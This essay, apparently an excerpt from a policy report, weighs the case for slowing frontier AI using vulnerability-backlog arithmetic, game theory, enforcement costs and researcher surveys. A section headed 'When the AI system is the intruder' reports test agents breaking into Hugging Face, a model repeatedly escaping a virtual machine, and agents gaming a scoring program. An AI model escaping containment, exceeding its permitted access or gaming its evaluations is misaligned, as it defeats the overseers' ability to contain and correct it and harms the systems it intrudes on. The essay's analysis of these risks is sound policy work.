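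Carlsmith also warns against demanding near-proof, because waiting is harmful too. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a further 0.1% annual risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects without any help from AI. If a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about future generations. By this test, even Dalrymple's 5–8% could justify a few years' delay if research was reducing the risk fast enough. The calculation assumes that everyone observes the slowdown and that it has no other bad effects.

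### A backlog of flaws

Anthropic's project to repair important software with Mythos Preview soon ran into the problem described in the second premise of the security argument. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. A message on an Openwall mailing list (2026) puts the totals for all severity levels at 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

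Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic explained that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before public disclosure, it had probably missed some patches, and many maintainers were already overloaded. This is plausible, but it means the May figures exaggerate how far behind the maintainers would eventually fall.

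A made-up example shows how such a backlog develops. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and defenders repair 600 in the first month. Their capacity then grows by 10% a month, to 660 in the second month, 726 in the third and so on. The number of flaws waiting after n months is

B(n) = 1,000n − 6,000(1.1ⁿ − 1)

After six months, the backlog is about 1,370 flaws. In the seventh month, defenders can repair 1,063, more than AI finds, so the backlog starts to shrink. They clear it during the eleventh month.

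Now suppose every developer stops training new models on the first day. The calculation doesn't change, because existing models still find 1,000 flaws a month. A pause in training only prevents that rate from rising, so its value depends on how much the next model would have raised it. The table compares three possibilities, with any new model arriving at the start of the fourth month.

| | Largest backlog | Defenders clear it in |
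|---|---|---|
| No new model | About 1,370 | Month 11 |
| A new model doubles discovery | About 8,290 | Month 22 |
| A new model doubles both discovery and repair | About 1,730 | Month 10 |

If the new model only finds flaws, the pause saves defenders almost a year. If it helps equally with fixing them, the backlog of unfixed flaws peaks a little higher without a pause, but defenders clear it sooner and fix many more flaws. The security argument for pausing training therefore depends on new models helping more with finding flaws than with fixing them.

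Microsoft's experience suggests that repairs can speed up quickly. Schneier (2026) noted in *Entries Tagged "AI"* that the company fixed about 570 flaws in its July update, 620 in August and 972 in September. That is a rise of about 70% in two months, compared with 21% in the example. But Microsoft employs people to fix its own software, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Anthropic found that companies using its public models on their own code were patching flaws faster than those volunteers.

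The example also leaves out who finds the flaws. A flaw exists before anyone discovers it, so the software doesn't become safer if defenders stop looking. The backlog is dangerous because attackers may find the same flaws or learn of them from a leak. Schneier also pointed out that AI can study a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. A flaw should therefore count as repaired only once users have installed the patch, which can take much longer than writing it.

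Schneier expected the number of flaws found to keep rising as AI improves, then to fall as flaws run out. If he is right, a pause could let defenders fix most of the flaws existing models can find before a stronger model finds more. This is a better reason for a pause than the hope of slowing today's attackers.

### Rivals who keep going

A slowdown achieves much less if attackers or rival states ignore it. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for one in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

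Criminals would not comply with a pause, but few could afford to train a frontier model. If the leading developers stopped, criminals would probably have to wait longer for better tools, though they could keep using the ones they had. A hostile state that trains its own models is a more serious problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that a race between countries may be less hopeless. He imagines that the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose your government values extinction at 0, a future led by your country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.5, and a shared one at 0.75, and that each country is equally likely to win if both race.

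| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½(0.50) + ½(0.20) = 0.35 |

A country does better by racing if its rival races, but by going slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both countries can safely go slowly as long as each trusts the other to do the same, and assuming that the other will cheat may start the race.

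This reply to the objection about rivals is much weaker for the security argument. A system that nobody can control endangers the country that builds it, so that country has its own reason to hold back. But a model that finds flaws in other countries' software is useful to a government's hackers, and it becomes more useful if those countries stop building their own. The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits the security case better than the alignment case.

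Governments that don't believe in the danger are still a problem for the alignment argument. Carlsmith concedes that they might race whatever anyone else did and have no interest in an agreement. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China and protecting models from theft, so that democratic countries can slow down without losing their lead. But they could slow down only as much as the lead allows, and China has less reason to cooperate with countries that are trying to keep it behind.

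### Defenders who need better models

Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that defenders have one lasting advantage, which is that attackers can never use a flaw again once defenders patch it. Digital Today reports that he expected defence to become stronger than attack in the long run, after several years of persistent break-ins. He worried most about cars, refrigerators and old financial systems, which can be difficult or impossible to update.

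This objection is more serious for the security argument, because the delay is meant to help defenders and a pause might deprive them of better tools. The backlog example can serve as a rough illustration. If a pause halved the growth in repair capacity from 10% to 5% a month, the backlog would peak at about 2,480 after 11 months. That is worse than the 1,370 in the original example but much better than the 8,290 if a new model doubles discovery alone. The pause would still be worthwhile if the new model would have doubled only discovery, but not if it would have doubled repairs too.

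Evidence from spring 2026 gives some support to a pause. Anthropic said that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them. It also said that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. A model that was only better at finding flaws would have added to maintainers' work, and defenders could have achieved a lot with the models they already had. This argument for a pause gets weaker as models take over more of the checking and patching.

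Alignment researchers also need capable models. Pachocki observes that progress in alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only when models began to reason in writing. A halt that stopped researchers from experimenting on advanced models would waste much of the time it gained. Carlsmith therefore wants alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, to continue during a slowdown. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some problems may appear only in systems more capable than today's.

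### The powers needed for enforcement

In October 2025, the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai suggested that everyone involved in AI worldwide should limit their computing power, much as countries limit nuclear weapons under the non-proliferation treaty. She told the newspaper *taz*, as quoted in German in t3n's *KI und Quantencomputer*, that this would slow things down and "give us time" to deal with the risks. She was more worried about AI than about quantum computers. A year later, she belonged to the group that reviewed Anthropic's lattice attack.

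Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, doubts that physical controls would work as well for AI, because it has no real equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips are the closest thing. Carlsmith points out that only a few companies make these chips or the machines that produce them, and that large data centres are hard to hide. He thinks a broad coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system capable of ending the world.

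Better algorithms would gradually undermine such controls. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a fraction f of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in

8 × log₂(1/f) months

This is about 27 months for a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and 53 months for one with a hundredth. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed up that improvement.

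Governments could try to police research as well as chips, but a researcher can work on an algorithm almost anywhere. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance required to rule out secret projects would be "extremely scary". Approving new systems would also be difficult, because a country's safety case might contain its most valuable technical secrets, which it would not want a rival's inspectors to see. Governments might respond by merging their projects into one, or by letting the strongest country enforce the rules, but either would concentrate a great deal of power.

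Supporters of a slowdown have two replies. Carlsmith notes that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power, in a company or a government. And thezvi accepts that somebody would have to hold the power to slow AI, but sees this as a reason to start working out the safest arrangement now. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that anyone will find a safe arrangement.

The enforcement objection weakens the alignment argument more than the security argument. If a single uncontrolled system could be catastrophic, nearly everyone would have to comply, perhaps for years. Partial compliance is more useful for security, because fewer attackers with strong models should mean fewer break-ins. Gyges favors safety evaluations and conditions for release over a moratorium, and these would also meet many security concerns. But stopping attackers from using existing models would require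 controlling what people run on their own computers, which might take even more surveillance.

### When the AI system is the intruder

The threats from human attackers and uncontrolled AI systems can overlap, although the table of differences treats them as separate. They overlapped in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki expects the distinction between misuse and misalignment to become even less clear, because an agent trained to attack may go beyond what its operator wanted.

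On alignment, he adds that the agents in the incident followed their training not to trick people into helping them, but broke other limits they had learned to respect in different settings. This supports his second premise, that developers can't predict which lessons from training will carry over to a new situation.

One response from the security field was that the containment had failed. On 4 September Schneier drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to isolate untrusted programs. The tester concluded that an ordinary virtual machine has too many exploitable features to hold a capable agent. An engineer who accepts this can build a stronger barrier without knowing why the agent tried to escape.

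Four days later, Schneier republished an essay he had written with Barath Raghavan that came closer to alignment research. They compared AI agents to genies, which grant a wish exactly as worded, and cited the July intrusion as one of three examples. They proposed a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. The idea resembles what Pachocki calls goal alignment, which is whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it.

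Schneier and Raghavan thought the model was stealing the answers to its test. According to OpenAI, most of the agents were trying to satisfy a scoring program they had misunderstood. That account fits the comparison with genies even better, because the agents were acting on a guess about what someone wanted.

Schneier had taken up part of the alignment argument, but not its conclusion. The genie in his comparison has no plans of its own, whereas Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives. Schneier and Raghavan ended by encouraging ordinary people to help decide how society uses AI, as they have with earlier technologies through laws, courts and unions. They did not call for a pause. Kalai had earlier combined the security and alignment arguments. She worried that terrorists would use AI to develop weapons, and also said that nobody knew whether AI itself was safe.

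The containment explanation is related to the backlog of flaws because the barriers around a model under test are made of software. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in that software. As models get better at finding flaws, they become harder to contain. A pause in training would help more directly here than with the backlog, because developers would not be creating stronger models that they might fail to contain. It would not make existing models safer to test.

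Amodei cited the incident as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By November he was stressing what developers could do about such risks, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back.

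A security engineer could agree with most of that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls it the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for future systems. The July incident can't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI's containment and response were both poor. If a system escaped from a well-isolated test even though staff responded promptly, that would be much stronger evidence that good engineering is not enough.

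## How representative the letters are, and how the press reported them

Surveys can help show how many specialists agree with the open letters. But researchers have mostly surveyed people who publish on AI, and those people disagree about how fast AI development should go.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran one of the best-known surveys of AI researchers in October 2023, seven months after the letter that called for a six-month pause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. The group emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 to take part. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded (15%).

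Participants chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Of those who answered, 4.8% wanted much slower progress (the option closest to a pause), 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster. Slightly more people wanted AI to speed up (38%) than to slow down (35%).

With a 15% response rate, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Suppose researchers who wanted slower progress were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share s would then satisfy

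2s / (2s + (1 − s)) = 0.347

which gives s ≈ 0.21, so about 21% of researchers would want slower progress instead of 35%. So large a difference is unlikely, because the invitation described the survey only vaguely. In the peer-reviewed version, which has the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that most groups they checked had responded at similar rates.

The survey's age is a bigger problem. Participants' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced a solution to such a problem less than three years later. Participants who expected this to take until 2050 may since have changed their minds about how fast AI should advance.

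In September 2026, AI Impacts published results from a later survey, which it had conducted in 2024. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, doesn't report how fast respondents wanted AI to develop, so it doesn't show whether AI Impacts asked that question again. Any answers would predate Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed a broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site, including scientists who only apply AI in their own subjects. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

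Four in ten of these researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). They could include people who were content with the current speed, so the result doesn't show that four in ten wanted a slowdown.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer to asking about a pause in a survey that 475 of its members answered. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. But 82% wanted public control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that private companies develop, so many members evidently wanted strong rules without a halt. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

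Only one of these surveys of researchers was done after the events of summer 2026. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October, and almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems to be developed more slowly, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Even if Cybernews had picked them at random, with a sample of that size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. The survey therefore can't show whether support for slowing has grown since 2023.

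The public seems keener on slowing AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026), over half of American adults thought it would be a good thing.

| Who answered | What they considered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences and in one journal, 2023 | The best speed for humanity's future | 35% slower, 27% current, 38% faster |
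| 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | About 40% against, 29% for |
| 475 members of an AI society | Pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place | 70% against |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Slowing the most advanced systems | Almost 40% for |
| 1,277 US adults, September 2026 | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |

None of these surveys covers cryptographers, mathematicians or security researchers as professions, and no survey seems to have asked them about a pause. The closest is a survey of 111 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It includes cybersecurity, but it concerns the risks and opportunities of using advanced AI more than the speed of development. The researchers' employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, says on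 its *AI and the Future of National Security* page that it ran the project in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

Anyone who claims that most cryptographers or most mathematicians support a slowdown, or oppose one, is therefore guessing.

### Why surveys and letters can disagree

Nobody can work out from a list of signatures what share of a profession agrees with a letter. Suppose a profession has 10,000 members, 30% of them want AI development to slow down, and 2% of those supporters sign a letter. The letter gets 60 signatures. It would also get 60 if support were a tenth as high, at 3%, but 20% of supporters signed.

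Self-selection can make a large difference even when taking part requires less commitment than signing a public letter. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people at a public event on the subject at Harvard, surveyed before it began. The paper attributes the gap to a combination of who chose to come, changes in the question, and more than two years of progress in AI.

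Organisers also decide who may sign. The July statement was for employees of AI companies, and the September letter to the Royal Society's president was for fellows without significant ties to those companies. Colleagues who disagreed could not record their opposition on either document. A survey can record disagreement, but only from people who respond.

The wording of a question matters as much as who answers it. AI Impacts told participants to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so they did not have to consider rivals who might keep going. A researcher could want slower progress under that assumption and still oppose a pause that only American companies observed.

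How worried respondents appear to be about extinction depends partly on the question. Between 38% and 51% of participants in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

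The same person could easily give both answers. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the 3% as evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology. They make a fairer criticism of AI Impacts when they argue that asking people to put a probability on extinction hides how uncertain those people are. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that small changes in a question can produce very different answers.

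People who worry about AI also don't necessarily want to slow it down. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to help criminals might want development to slow down, speed up or continue at its current pace.

Letters have some advantages over surveys. The mathematicians wrote to the Royal Society's president eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, whereas AI Impacts took about two years to publish its 2024 survey. Because letters name their signers, others can also ask them what they meant, as Struckman and Kupiec did in 2023, which isn't possible with anonymous survey respondents.

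### Headlines and documents

Most people learn about a letter from a headline, and CNN's report on the July statement overstated what the signers had requested. Gold wrote in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development. The signers had instead asked the government to help develop tools to pace AI, because society "may need the option to buy time".

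Gold quoted the sentence about buying time, so anyone who read further could have noticed the difference. Shivam wrote in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the document was "not a call to pause AI development" and did not propose slowing today's models. That is true of the shared text, but CNN's headline would have been accurate about signers such as Leo Gao, who wanted a slowdown.

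People misread CIRG, the group of cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's lattice attack, in a different way. When people noticed its website in late November, many mistook the group's existence for an official alarm from cryptographers. According to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* (2026), the group's stated purpose on the website is only to review advances in codebreaking and give advice. Forming such a group doesn't in itself signal an emergency, but several members had already seen the attack and so had some reason for concern.

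CryptoPotato's headline is too reassuring. The main cryptographer behind it, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, complained about exaggerated rumours but also called for testing existing codes with advanced AI, which suggests he thinks such tests could find weaknesses.

Much of the remaining reassurance came from people who work on Bitcoin. Matt Corallo, who contributes to its main software, thought the news was "probably a nothingburger" in practice, but also "worth taking seriously as an indication of what's to come". Adam Back, who invented an early digital proof-of-work system, wrote that "the cryptography sky is not falling!" They were right about the lattice attack, but someone who read only the headline would have been badly prepared for the National Security Agency's warning of 2 December.

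Times Higher Education's headline on the mathematicians' letter said that fellows had urged the Royal Society to declare an AI emergency. The signers had asked the Society to "convey this view to government and the media", which in practice would have been similar. A reader of the headline might still have assumed that the letter demanded a pause, but it does not.

Luckhurst's headline was instead about whether AI was an existential threat to mathematics. That was the Fields medallists' concern, whereas the 42 fellows had written about dangers to everyone. Luckhurst reports the fellows' warning in the article, but anyone who read only the headline could have taken it for a profession's concern about its own future, which would worry most people less because they are not mathematicians.

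### Whether the signers know enough about AI

One can reasonably ask what a number theorist or a cryptographer knows about the dangers of AI, and the same question applies to most AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about a tenth of those emailed. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea, basic to alignment research, that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

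In Field's study, only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. The abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism about AI risk, but the survey supports this only weakly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave participants a short passage on AI to read, their views hardly changed, whichever passage they got.

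The sample has its own bias. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Field also warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which could have inflated the finding that 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Critics of the outside signers have a better argument in an old finding from the sociology of technology, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite. People who work closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. An outsider who has seen an impressive proof may know little about the model's failures. But AI researchers in 2023 were close to the technology and still expected it to take decades to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, so being close didn't make them good at predicting its progress.

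The relevant expertise depends on the claim. Vaikuntanathan can judge whether a model's attack breaks a code without knowing how to train a model. He and most security engineers would need other knowledge to judge whether the model might pursue its own aims.

Outside specialists disagree on that larger question too. In late November 2026, Common Dreams quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted companies to "immediately stop training new frontier models" while governments negotiated a deal with China. Unlike the cryptographers and the 42 fellows, he asked for a halt. The same article quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who said there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who control the software. Fithian's subject is closer to machine learning, but neither statistics nor cosmology settles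 whether AI will escape human control, so anyone who dismisses Fithian for lack of expertise can't rely on Prescod-Weinstein either.

If only people who build frontier models could comment on how fast to build them, hardly anyone without a financial stake would be left.

### Whether the signers have something to gain

Many AI researchers saw company leaders' predictions of imminent superhuman AI as marketing, according to *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), an AFP report in The Star. The suspicion extends to employees who own shares. But it is hard to tell whether a slowdown would help or hurt them financially, because it could reduce their company's sales or protect it from newer competitors.

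According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the people in the alignment field who warn most urgently of extinction form a small community. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, both issued alarming warnings in the autumn of 2026, and they are married to each other. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but their warnings don't count as two fully independent judgements.

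Some of these organisations also depend on the companies they assess. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. Critics quoted by Mother Jones asked how well METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

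The main advantage of hearing from specialists outside the field is their independence. The 42 fellows didn't need Anthropic's permission to write to the Royal Society, and a cryptographer's career doesn't depend on whether people fear AI. But both still rely partly on what AI companies choose to publish.

If a speaker's interests are a reason to discount warnings, they are also a reason to discount reassurance, because people who oppose a slowdown have interests too. The AI researchers who rejected a pause in research were voting on their own work, and a Bitcoin developer has reason to hope that nobody panics about encryption.

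Fithian used the point about interests to argue for a slowdown. He was responding to Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had just warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. Fithian broadly agreed with the warning but noted that Wang had not offered to slow down at Meta or asked the government to step in. A company loses no money by issuing such a warning, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity. Delaying a profitable product would be stronger evidence.
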